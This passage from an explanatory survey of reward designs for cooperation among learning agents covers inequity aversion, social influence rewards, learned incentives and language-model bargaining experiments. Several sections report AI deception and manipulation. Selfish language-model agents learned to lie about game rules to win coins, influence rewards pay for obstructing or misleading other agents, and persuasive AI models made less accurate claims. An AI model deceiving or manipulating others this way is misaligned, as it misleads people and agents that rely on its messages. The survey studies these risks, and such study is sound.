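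Demir and colleagues tested the corrections in a version of Harvest where the beam removed an agent from play for 25 steps instead of reducing its reward. Five of the ten agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. With the corrections, both types harvested apples and attacked each other less.

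The uncorrected penalty could be much larger than the reward. As a rough estimate, if every agent eats one apple every ten steps, a low-reward agent earns 0.05 per step, while its envy penalty, with the α of 3 used in this game, is about 1.5 per step. Eating more would still reduce the penalty, so standing still isn't the best response. The agents presumably failed to learn this because most of the penalty depended on what others did.

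Demir and colleagues also tried a related method that penalises an agent when the ratio of others' rewards to its own strays from a target. When the target was equality, low-reward agents mostly attacked high-reward ones, because this narrowed the gap. Their corrected version of the method stopped low-reward agents from singling out high-reward ones.

The other main test was a two-agent game called Coins, in which each agent has its own colour of coin. An agent earns a reward for taking any coin, but if it takes the other agent's coin, the other agent loses some reward. The low-reward agent earned 0.5 per coin and lost 1 when the other took one of its coins, while the high-reward agent earned 1.5 and lost 3. Selfish agents took every coin they could, and their average reward fell to about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion led to partial cooperation, and both agents learned to take only their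 own coins when the corrections were used.

These results come from ten training runs per method, and Demir and colleagues tuned the ordinary version too. But they tested the three corrections together, so it isn't clear how much each one contributes. The corrected versions also had extra weights to tune. Rescaling compares an agent's performance with what it has achieved so far rather than what it could achieve, so an agent that has always done badly can score close to 1 whenever it does slightly better.

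### Adding altruism to fairness

An agent can satisfy a preference for equality when everyone is equally badly off. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, therefore combined it with a direct interest in the other agents' rewards. For two agents with non-negative rewards, each one maximises

u = [w·R_own^ρ + (1 − w)·R_other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

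R_own and R_other are the rewards each agent gets from the current step onwards. The weight w determines how selfish the agent is, and ρ determines how much it cares about equality. When ρ is 1, the formula is a plain weighted average. As ρ falls, unequal outcomes are worth less.

Wei and colleagues used a w of 0.3, so each agent gave its partner's reward more weight than its own. The table shows what three ways of dividing a total of 10 are worth to an agent, with the ρ of 0.2 that they chose for Cleanup and without any concern for equality:

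| Own reward | Partner's reward | Value with ρ = 1 | Value with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 1.68 |

With altruism alone, the agent would most prefer that its partner have everything. If both agents had this preference, each would prefer that the other take the apples. The fairness exponent makes the equal split the best of the three.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup and Harvest. In the main Cleanup test, the cleaning beam failed half the time, so one agent could not easily do all the work. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode on average.

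| Reward | Cleanup: runs in which both agents cleaned | Cleanup: total reward per step | Harvest: total reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Team reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

When the beam always worked, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs under the combined reward and in 3 of 10 under inequity aversion.

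The agents given the team reward earned less total reward than those given the combined reward, even though total reward was what they were trying to maximise. In all ten Cleanup runs, one of them cleaned and the other only ate, which was evidently worse than the best arrangement available. With the combined reward, an agent that only eats gets almost no value from its apples while its partner has none, so it has a strong reason to change its behaviour. A reward that isn't factored can therefore produce a higher G than training on G itself does, if it steers learners away from a bad equilibrium.

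Wei and colleagues varied agents' altruism and their concern for equality. In Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning, but equality collapsed when agents cared almost only about their partners. More concern for equality made the work and the rewards more even without increasing the total amount of cleaning. In Harvest, altruism was much more effective than concern for equality.

The advantage over inequity aversion is less certain than it appears in the table. The Harvest results use only one random seed per method. Inequity aversion did worse there than selfishness, whereas Hughes and colleagues found that it helped in groups of five, so the result may not carry over to larger groups. Wei and colleagues also note that their agents tend not to punish free riders. In larger groups, other agents' rewards would add noise to each agent's learning signal, as they do with a team reward.

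### Inequity aversion in language models

Language models learn from text written by people, so they might show some inequity aversion without any added reward. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated α and β for language models using the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. For comparison, the paper gives typical human values as 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β.

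Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player with an α of 0.6 rejects offers below about 27% of the total, and a player with an α of 1 rejects offers below about 33%. The researchers estimated α from this threshold. Their estimate of β is less reliable because they based it on the average offer, and even a selfish player may make a generous offer to avoid rejection.

*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would pay to punish unfairness between others. A model saw one player divide $30 with another. The model could accept the division and receive $10, or give up part of the $10 to wipe out the first player's earnings. DeepSeek-v3 punished unequal divisions consistently, almost regardless of the cost. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3 also punished often, while Qwen-2.5 rarely did.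 The average for 54 human participants was close to that of the GPT models. But the prompts gave each model a character with set levels of traits such as empathy and altruism, so the results don't show how the models would behave by default. All five models are also old by now.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents based on Google's Gemini Pro cooperated in repeated games and often reasoned about fairness. In their example, however, the agent's prompt included an explanation that everyone would gain from lower bids and an instruction to try to establish cooperation. When agents were instructed only to maximise their own profit in the current round, repeated play led to the Nash equilibrium.

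## Social influence as an added reward

Inequity aversion works only if agents can see one another's rewards. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) proposed an intrinsic reward for which agents need to see only one another's actions. An agent earns this *social influence* reward when its action changes what another agent does. Jaques and colleagues expected agents with this reward to learn to coordinate, and to communicate where that helps.

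### Calculating influence

The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of the environment's reward and its influence on the other agents:

reward_i = w_1 · (reward from the environment) + w_2 · influence_i

influence_i = Σ_j Σ_a p_j(a | a_i) · log[p_j(a | a_i) ÷ p̄_j(a)]

Here p_j(a | a_i) is the probability that agent j takes action a given that agent i took action a_i, and p̄_j(a) is the average of that probability over all the actions agent i could have taken, weighted by agent i's policy. The inner sum is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if agent j's probabilities given a_i match the average, and positive otherwise.

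Suppose agent 1 can see an apple patch that agent 2 can't see. With logarithms to base 2, the rewards are:

| Agent 1's action | How often it does this | Chance that agent 2 heads for the patch | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks towards the patch | 20% | 90% | 1.32 |
| Stands still | 80% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Average | | 26% | 0.36 |

The reward for walking is 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.26) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.74) = 1.32. Walking earns more than standing still because agent 1 seldom walks, so walking moves agent 2 further from its average behaviour.

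The average of 0.36 is the *mutual information* between the two agents' actions, which is how much seeing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. Here, seeing agent 1's action reduces an observer's uncertainty about agent 2's action from 0.83 bits to an average of 0.47, a difference of 0.36. Jaques and colleagues prove that the expected influence reward always equals the mutual information. An agent that always does the same thing therefore earns no influence reward, because seeing its action doesn't reduce uncertainty about what the other agent will do.

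If agent 2 kept responding in the same way, agent 1 could raise its average influence to 0.53 by walking half the time. But if the patch has apples only 20% of the time, at least three of every five walks would lead agent 2 to an empty patch. Agent 1 would still earn more influence reward this way. The signal stays truthful only if agent 1 has its own reason to walk towards apples, or if agent 2 learns to stop responding to false signals.

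Two agents that see the same apple will both walk towards it without influencing each other. To avoid rewarding such coincidences, the program changes only agent i's action and keeps what agent j sees and remembers the same. COMA similarly varies one agent's action, but compares the team's expected reward instead of another agent's behaviour.

### Three experiments

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the reward on groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, the apple games from the previous section. Each version had a control group with the same network design but no influence reward.

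In the first version, agents designated as influencers acted first, and the others saw their actions before choosing. The program took the probabilities directly from the other agents' policies. The best settings had one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. In Cleanup, the best setting also rewarded the agents that responded to the influencer, so the gain there may not come from the influencer's reward alone.

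The second version gave each agent a message channel. At every step, an agent sent one symbol from a small vocabulary, and the others received it at the next step. The best settings used nine symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. A separate policy chose the symbols and learned from the influence reward, while the policy for moving and eating learned only from the environment's reward. In Cleanup, the symbol policy worked best with no reward for apples.

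In the third version, each agent trained a network to predict the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view of the map. It used these predictions to estimate its influence, so it needed no access to the other agents' policies. An agent earned the reward only for influencing agents it could see, because the predictions were less reliable for agents out of sight.

The supplementary material gives the group's total reward at the end of training:

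| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, as Hughes and colleagues reported it | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat selfish agents in both games. This list of results omits the controls, but the learning curves show that the influence reward produced a gain beyond that from the extra information or the extra network. With messages, this gain held for most of training.

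One Cleanup run shows how influence can lead to cooperation. A single influencer learned to walk only when it was going after an apple and to stand still otherwise, while the other agents wandered as they waited for apples to grow. Its movement became a binary signal. When it walked towards an apple outside another agent's view, that agent could infer the apple was there, and when it stood still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that none had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues saw something similar in Harvest.

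They also built a simpler test in which one agent was trapped in a box. The other could open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples. Selfish agents never opened the box once trained, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. Opening the box greatly changed what the trapped agent did, which produced a spike in the influence reward.

### Does influence work better than inequity aversion?

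Jaques and colleagues' agents outperformed inequity-averse agents in only three of the six comparisons in the table, and no single version did so in both games. Jaques and colleagues nevertheless claim that their agents outperform inequity-averse ones when they discuss the learned model of others. That version was well ahead in Cleanup but scored 588 in Harvest, compared with 750 for inequity aversion. A designer who had to choose a version before knowing the game could not count on outperforming inequity aversion.

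In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, a paper on agents that learn to reward one another, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) draw the opposite conclusion from the published Cleanup curves. Inequity aversion reached a score of about 250 after 160 million steps, while social influence reached 200 after 300 million. The disagreement arises partly because they used the curve for the version of social influence with visible actions, which also scores below inequity aversion in the table. The version with a learned model later reached 392.

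Neither comparison is controlled, because the figures for the two methods come from different papers. The influence figures also come from the best settings in a random search, with five training runs per setting. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues excluded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because one fewer harvester raises the group's total. Hughes and colleagues did the same, so the exclusion probably doesn't favour either method. The influence agents still did better than their controls when Jaques and colleagues weighted the total by how equally the agents shared it.

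Later reimplementations found much smaller effects. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) compared several rewards using PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, with settings tuned for each reward. In Cleanup, agents with the influence reward did only marginally better than selfish ones, and about as well as agents with a *curiosity* reward, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicted badly and has nothing to do with other agents. Groups in which each agent's reward took the others' rewards into account did better than both. In Harvest, the influence reward made no substantial difference.

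But Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps, compared with 300 million in the original Cleanup curve. Jaques and colleagues took at least 20 million steps to raise the influence reward to its full weight in their first experiment. Xiang and colleagues also rewarded all five agents for influence, whereas the best original Cleanup setting with visible actions had one influencer. Their results are good evidence that the reward doesn't help much early in training, but they provide little evidence about its effect after longer training.

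Heemskerk's master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2020), combined curiosity with *empowerment*, the family of rewards that includes social influence. He found no conclusive evidence that such rewards changed the results in either game. He used PPO without tuning it, and it failed altogether in Harvest. The public code for the games, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019), includes the version with a learned model of others. Its documentation shows results only for untuned PPO and describes A3C, the algorithm used in the original experiments, as untested. So none of this later work repeats the original experiments with the same algorithm and length of training.

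### Harmful influence earns the same reward

The influence formula contains neither G nor any agent's reward from the environment, so the influence reward is not factored. Suppose a delivery robot blocks a doorway 20% of the time. A second robot takes a long detour with probability 0.9 when the door is blocked and 0.1 when it is clear. These probabilities are the same as in the apple example, so the first robot earns 1.32 for blocking the door, as the other agent did for revealing the apples. At a weight of about 2.5, which worked best for the third version in Harvest, this influence would be worth more than two apples.

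Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that the outcome may depend on the task and on the weight given to influence. In their box test, the only special action, opening the box, was helpful. If an agent could also shut its neighbour in the box, that would change the neighbour's behaviour too, and the formula has no term that would reward this less than opening the box.

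The reward can also discourage agents from leaving each other alone. If five agents in Harvest each looked after a separate patch and ignored the rest, they might keep the whole orchard growing, but none would earn any influence reward. The third version makes this worse, because an agent earns the reward only while others are in view. Jaques and colleagues consider this acceptable, since people like to be near one another. But agents in Harvest need to spread out, which may partly explain why this version did so much worse there than the first.

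Jaques and colleagues describe social influence as empowerment over other agents' actions, which makes the risk clearer. An agent rewarded for empowerment seeks high mutual information between its actions and the future state of its surroundings, so it tries to reach positions from which it can bring about many different outcomes. A more capable agent would probably find easier ways to gain this kind of control over others, and obstructing another agent is often easier than helping it.

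### Can listeners ignore harmful messages?

Jaques and colleagues argue that the message channel avoids this problem. A message can't physically block anyone, and the listener learns how to act only from its own reward from the environment. If following a symbol earns the listener less reward, it learns to ignore that symbol, and the speaker loses its influence. A speaker should therefore keep its influence only if it sends useful information.

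Some of their results support this. Agents with the influence reward used symbols more consistently to indicate their actions. Listeners responded selectively, and an agent's influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents influenced more by messages also tended to get more reward from the environment, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

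These correlations don't establish that listening caused the higher earnings. Some settings may have produced better-trained agents, which were good at both using messages and collecting apples. The relationship is also fairly weak in Harvest. If 0.34 is an ordinary linear correlation, differences in influence account for only about 12% of the variation in reward.

Even if listening does cause the gain, a message that helps the listener can hurt the group. Suppose a speaker in Harvest tells another agent where to find the last apple in a patch. The listener gets an apple, the speaker gets its influence reward, and the patch never grows back. Selfish listeners learn to ignore only the messages that lower their own rewards, so this listener has no reason to stop listening.

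The argument also assumes that a listener finds out when a speaker has misled it. Jaques and colleagues note that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that lied would lose influence over time, and that this may not hold in a single encounter. Even repeated encounters don't rule out occasional lies. Suppose a listener gains 1 from following a true message and nothing from ignoring one. A speaker sends nine true messages and one false one, which costs the listener 8. If the listener can't tell which message is false, it still does better to follow all ten, for a gain of 9 − 8 = 1, than to ignore them all. If the lie earns the speaker 5, the pair gains 6 in total, compared with 10 if every message had been true.

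The speaker earns the same influence reward for lying as for telling the truth, because the listener responds to both in the same way. To protect itself, the listener has to recognise when the speaker gains by lying and ignore its messages in those cases. Jaques and colleagues cite a 1982 result by Crawford and Sobel that speakers convey less information as their interests diverge from the listener's. In that analysis, the listener understands the speaker's incentives and discounts its messages accordingly. A listener less capable than the speaker may not be able to do this.

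### When the speaker is more capable

Experiments on persuasion offer some evidence about listeners who are free to ignore a more capable speaker. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK how far they agreed with a policy before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI model that argued for it. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders shifted people's agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

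| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, and they stood to win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. No individual human persuader was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

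The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The agents in the apple games were much more limited, since a speaker with a vocabulary of nine symbols could send only about three bits per step. Those experiments therefore don't show what would happen if a speaker could send more arguments than the listener had time to check.

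More persuasive messages may also be less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study of 91,000 conversations, checked more than 466,000 claims that AI models made while trying to persuade people. On average the claims scored 77 out of 100 for accuracy, and 19% were mostly inaccurate. The most persuasive models and prompts tended to produce the least accurate claims, and additional training that made models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. Like an influence reward, this training favours messages that change the listener, true or not.

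The listeners in these studies had less protection than the agents in Cleanup. An agent that follows a false signal gets fewer apples and can learn from it, whereas a person who adopts a mistaken view of a policy after one conversation usually faces no immediate consequence. Even the people who donated money got no later feedback on whether they had been right to. The studies therefore show that the freedom to ignore a speaker gives little protection without such feedback, but they don't show that AI models could keep fooling a listener that repeatedly suffers for its mistakes. Among people who knew more about the issue beforehand, the AI still had a lead over human persuaders, though a smaller one (5.4 points compared with 7.0).

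### Paying only for helpful influence

A designer could keep the influence reward but limit it to certain kinds of influence. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines influence with curiosity, so that agents reward peers whose influence leads them to unfamiliar situations. This is meant to help a group explore, and it excludes influence that only keeps others doing what they already do. But an unfamiliar situation can be a bad one, so a robot could still earn the reward by forcing another onto an unfamiliar detour.

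Jaques and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy as future work: agents could estimate how their actions affect another agent's expected reward, which they call a form of "empathy". One way to write such a term is

helpful influence = Σ_a [p_j(a | a_i) − p̄_j(a)] · V(a)

where V(a) is the value of agent j taking action a. Suppose heading for the apple patch is worth 1 more than staying away, and taking the detour is worth 1 less than using the door. In both examples, agent i's action raised the probability of the response from 0.26 to 0.9. Revealing the apples now earns 0.64, and blocking the doorway earns −0.64.

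The choice of V determines who must benefit from the influence. If V is agent j's own expected reward, a speaker is still rewarded for leading a selfish harvester to the last apple in a patch. If V is the expected value of G, and agent i affects G only through agent j's actions, the formula gives exactly COMA's advantage for agent i's action. It then favours only influence that helps the group, as long as the estimate of G is accurate. In either case, agent i has to know or estimate a reward other than its own, and the original influence reward was attractive because it didn't require this.

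## Agents with cooperative rewards among agents without them

The methods so far mostly assume that one designer sets every agent's reward. In a mixed-motive group, each company can train its own agents for its own gain. Other agents may then exploit an agent with a cooperative reward, as selfish agents could exploit the guilty agents in Cleanup.

### Cooperative and selfish language models in one game

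In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play the bargaining game *Trust-and-Split*. In each of the game's ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Both hands and both requests become public before the next round.

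The pair does best if both tell the truth about their hands and the player with the winning hand takes all the coins. That player earns 100 and its partner earns nothing, so over many rounds each averages 50. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three ways, with eight random seeds for each. Selfish agents learned from their own payoff. *Summed-reward* agents learned from the two players' payoffs added together, which is a team reward. The remaining agents used a method called Advantage Alignment. The table shows the average payoff per round to the agent named on the left:

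| Agent | With a summed-reward partner | With a selfish partner | With an Advantage Alignment partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed-reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Selfish | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

Summed-reward agents did almost perfectly with each other but earned only 17.5 with a selfish partner, which earned 50.6. They would have averaged 25 if they had asked for all ten coins whenever they had the winning hand, so they probably gave up coins even in some rounds when they valued them more than their partner did. They had trained only with partners that shared their aim, so they had never needed to respond to a selfish one.

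Selfish play can arise without anyone intending it. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three games, using each model's own payoff as its reward, and all of them became greedy. Two of the games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a version of the bargaining game with three kinds of item, public values and no messages.

Selfish agents also learned to lie when they trained against a partner that could not adapt. One trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning. In some rounds, the agent had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, but the agent claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B agreed. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

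### Learning to cooperate selectively

An ordinary selfish learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues developed for small networks, instead assumes that the partner chooses actions more often when it expects to gain more from them. An agent can then influence its partner through its later responses. If the agent is generous only after its partner treats it well, the partner gains by doing so.

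Working out exactly how one agent's behaviour changes another's learning is too expensive for a language model. Advantage Alignment only adds a term to the credit for each of the agent's actions:

credit_t = A_own,t + β·γ·A_partner,t·(γ·A_own,t−1 + γ²·A_own,t−2 + …)

Here A_own,t is the agent's advantage in round t. Piche and colleagues estimated it as the agent's payoff from that round on, minus the average of that payoff across other games with the same random events. A_partner,t is the same quantity for the partner, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the weight of the added term.

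As an invented example, suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and leaving the coins to the partner has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the partner. If the previous round had an advantage of 2 for the agent, the credit for leaving the coins is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 3.86, so the agent learns to be generous after good treatment. If the previous round had an advantage of −2, the credit is −5.86, so it learns to be greedy after bad treatment. Without the added term, the credit would be −1 in both cases and the agent would learn to be selfish. This resembles *tit-for-tat*, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

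Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6 with each other in Trust-and-Split, although two of the eight seeds ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. When paired with selfish agents, Advantage Alignment agents earned 26.2 and their partners earned 30.0, so they lost much less than summed-reward agents did. They also somewhat exploited summed-reward agents, which never retaliated.

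Piche and colleagues then trained new selfish agents against fixed Advantage Alignment agents. The selfish agents learned to cooperate because cooperating earned them more than acting greedily. This is good evidence that the method can protect an agent from a partner trained to maximize its own reward, at least in this game.

In the other two games, Piche and colleagues used hand-written cooperators and defectors for comparison. In the bargaining game without messages, an unconditional cooperator earned 68.3 against a defector, which earned 141.7. An Advantage Alignment agent earned 82.0 against a defector, which earned 86.5. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent earned less than a defector only in the first round.

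Training requires the partner's rewards as well as the agent's own. A developer can get the partner's rewards by training an agent against copies of itself, and the agent no longer needs them after training. In half of the games, the partner could be an earlier version of the agent. Agents trained without these earlier versions became greedy in the bargaining game without messages.

The method is not yet reliable. All three attempts to train another model, Olmo 3 7B, with the same settings ended in malformed output. If β is too large, an agent can increase the added term by making its own results worse, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

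All the tests also had only two players. In the five-agent contribution game, an agent can punish a free rider only by withholding its own contribution, which lowers the payoffs of the free rider and the other three agents by 0.4 each.

### How selection can remove cooperative rewards

Even if some companies start with cooperative agents, they may switch to whichever agents earn more. In the table above, selfish agents earn 0.7 more than summed-reward agents when the partner is a summed-reward agent, and 10 more when the partner is selfish. If companies kept switching to the better earner, the summed-reward agents would disappear, and the average payoff would fall from 49.9 to 27.5.

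Advantage Alignment agents could survive this competition. They earn 11.6 more than selfish agents do when the partner uses Advantage Alignment, and 1.3 less when the partner is selfish. With random pairing, they earn more on average than selfish agents once they make up about 10% of the population. The 10% is rough because the averages include the seeds that failed.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, studied selection directly in Cleanup and Harvest. Each of 50 agents had a policy, which learned during play, and a small *reward network*, which turned the recent rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward. Evolution copied the reward networks of successful agents and made small random changes to them. In principle, it could have discovered guilt, envy or altruism. Wang and colleagues compared three arrangements:

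| How agents met | How evolution judged a reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | By the agent's own apples minus fines | No improvement in Cleanup, moderate improvement in Harvest |
| With agents of similar cooperativeness | By the agent's own apples minus fines | Very high group totals in both games |
| At random, with one reward network for all five players | By the group's total | About as high as with sorted groups |

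The group's total reward in Cleanup fell to about zero under random matching, the same as without any intrinsic reward. Sorting the agents without giving them reward networks didn't help either, so the good results required both sorting and reward networks.

In the contribution game, random matching selects against cooperation. Contributors and free riders have the same number of contributing partners on average, so free riders earn 0.6 more by not contributing, and they spread. Each contributing partner is worth 0.4, so contributors earn more only if they have, on average, over 1.5 more contributing partners than free riders have, which sorting can achieve.

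With a shared reward network, all five agents in a group have the same intrinsic reward, so a selfish reward can't spread through agents that exploit neighbours with a cooperative one. Evolution selects rewards by the group's total, which each contribution raises by 1.

Both remedies are difficult to apply among rival companies. Sorting requires an honest sign of cooperativeness, and Wang and colleagues note that one is not normally available. In Cleanup they used the time an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode, and in Harvest they used how far its reward fell below the group's average. An agent that planned across episodes could clean in one episode to get better partners for the next, then let them do the cleaning. A shared reward requires a single designer who can set it for every member of the group.

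### Learned incentives

A selfish agent may have its own reasons to pay others to cooperate. In the method that Yang and colleagues call *Learning to Incentivize Others* (LIO), each agent learns an *incentive function*. This takes what the agent sees and what the others have just done, and gives each of them an extra reward between zero and a fixed cap. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and each one updates its policy using its own reward plus the incentives it received.
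2. They play another episode with the updated policies.
3. Each giver changes its incentive function to increase its own reward from the environment in the new episode, minus a cost for the incentives it gave in the first.

The giver therefore learns how the rewards it gives change what others learn. An ordinary learner with a "give reward" action gets little feedback about this effect, because it usually appears only in later episodes.

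Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Escape Room. One agent must pull a lever, for a penalty of 1, before another can leave through a door for a reward of 10. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best total of 9, while ordinary learners ended with negative totals. Learners with a "give reward" action succeeded only in some runs. In a small two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Their total approached that of a centrally controlled pair.

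The agent that gives rewards is penalized for them when its incentive function is trained, but not when its policy is trained. It must observe the other agents' actions and predict how they will learn. Yang and colleagues showed in the Escape Room game that it can estimate the others' policies from their behaviour, but it still needs to know what they observe and what rewards they receive.

An agent can also use incentives to exploit others. Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The LIO agent learned to reward its partner for cooperating while defecting itself.

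A payment just above 1 is enough to get the partner to cooperate with a defector, because the partner gets −3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. If the payment is real money, 1.1 leaves the partner's owner with −1.9, slightly better than if both had defected. If the payment exists only in the training signal, the owner is left with −3. So if a company lets outsiders add to its agent's reward, they can retrain the agent for their own benefit. LIO agents can't refuse an incentive, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent misuse.

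The agent that receives the incentives might cheat too. In Cleanup, the apple-eating agent at first gave its partner much larger rewards for cleaning waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Late in training, it began rewarding misses as well. Yang and colleagues suggest it had forgotten the difference because its partner no longer missed. A strategic partner could then have earned rewards without cleaning anything.

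### Exchanging reward differences

LIO's fixed cap causes problems when the environment's rewards change. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma became ten times larger, defecting would gain an agent 10 instead of 1, which is more than the cap of 3 could offset. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, avoid this with a method called DRIVE, in which the incentives are differences between the agents' own rewards:

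1. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the sender's reward.
3. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward. A neighbour subtracts its reply from its own reward, or its lowest reply if it answered several senders.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lone defector sends its reward of 0. If its partner has cooperated and been exploited every time, the partner's average is −3, so it replies with −3 − 0 = −3. This swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with −3 and the partner with 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does. It gives −1 instead of −3 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −2 if the partner defects. The differences scale with the rewards, so cooperating is still better if all payoffs are multiplied by ten.

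(The formula in Altmann and colleagues' short version of the paper has two signs reversed. It would raise the defector's reward to 3 instead of lowering it to −3.)

DRIVE penalizes repeated exploitation more than a single defection. If both agents have usually cooperated, the partner's average is still about −1, so its reply is about −1 and the defector gets −1, the same as if it had cooperated. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one unlucky result would not trigger a large penalty.

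DRIVE was tested in the prisoner's dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve, with 20 runs for each. When rewards stayed the same, it did about as well as MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value. When rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated during training, DRIVE maintained cooperation apart from brief dips, while MATE did much worse in almost every case. LIO also did worse than DRIVE everywhere except in Coins with four agents.

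With DRIVE, the agent that is ahead gives reward to the agents that are behind. In larger groups, the amounts lost and gained don't balance. If four neighbours are each 3 behind, the sender loses 3 but the neighbours gain 12 in total. This is harmless in a training signal, but with real money someone would have to supply the other 9.

Agents don't need to see one another's actions, but they must report their rewards honestly. A defector that sends no rewards and answers no requests avoids the penalty. It keeps its reward of 0, instead of the −1 it would get for cooperating, until its partner learns to defect too. Altmann and colleagues argue that withholding requests brings no stable advantage, because the agent also gives up the benefits of the exchange. But a temporary advantage may be enough for an agent designed to exploit newcomers.

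False replies are probably a more serious problem. If a neighbour replies −100 instead of −3, the sender loses another 97, and the formula adds 97 to the neighbour's own reward. One false reply is enough to cause this loss, because the sender uses the lowest reply it gets. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation and suggest random audits as future work.

### Do more capable models cooperate less?

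*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player contribution game. When the models played each game only once, the five newer ones almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% in the contribution game.

Earlier studies found that models trained to reason cooperate less. In CoopEval, newer models defected whether or not they reasoned. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, defected with reasoning switched on or off. But the prompts told every model to maximise its own points, and in a single game, defecting is how to do that. GPT-4o, an older model, sometimes recognised the best action but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. The results therefore show that newer models are better at following a selfish instruction, but not that they are more selfish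 by default. In Malenfant's information game, Fable 5 usually gave up some of its own reward to protect its partner, although it is newer than all six models in CoopEval.

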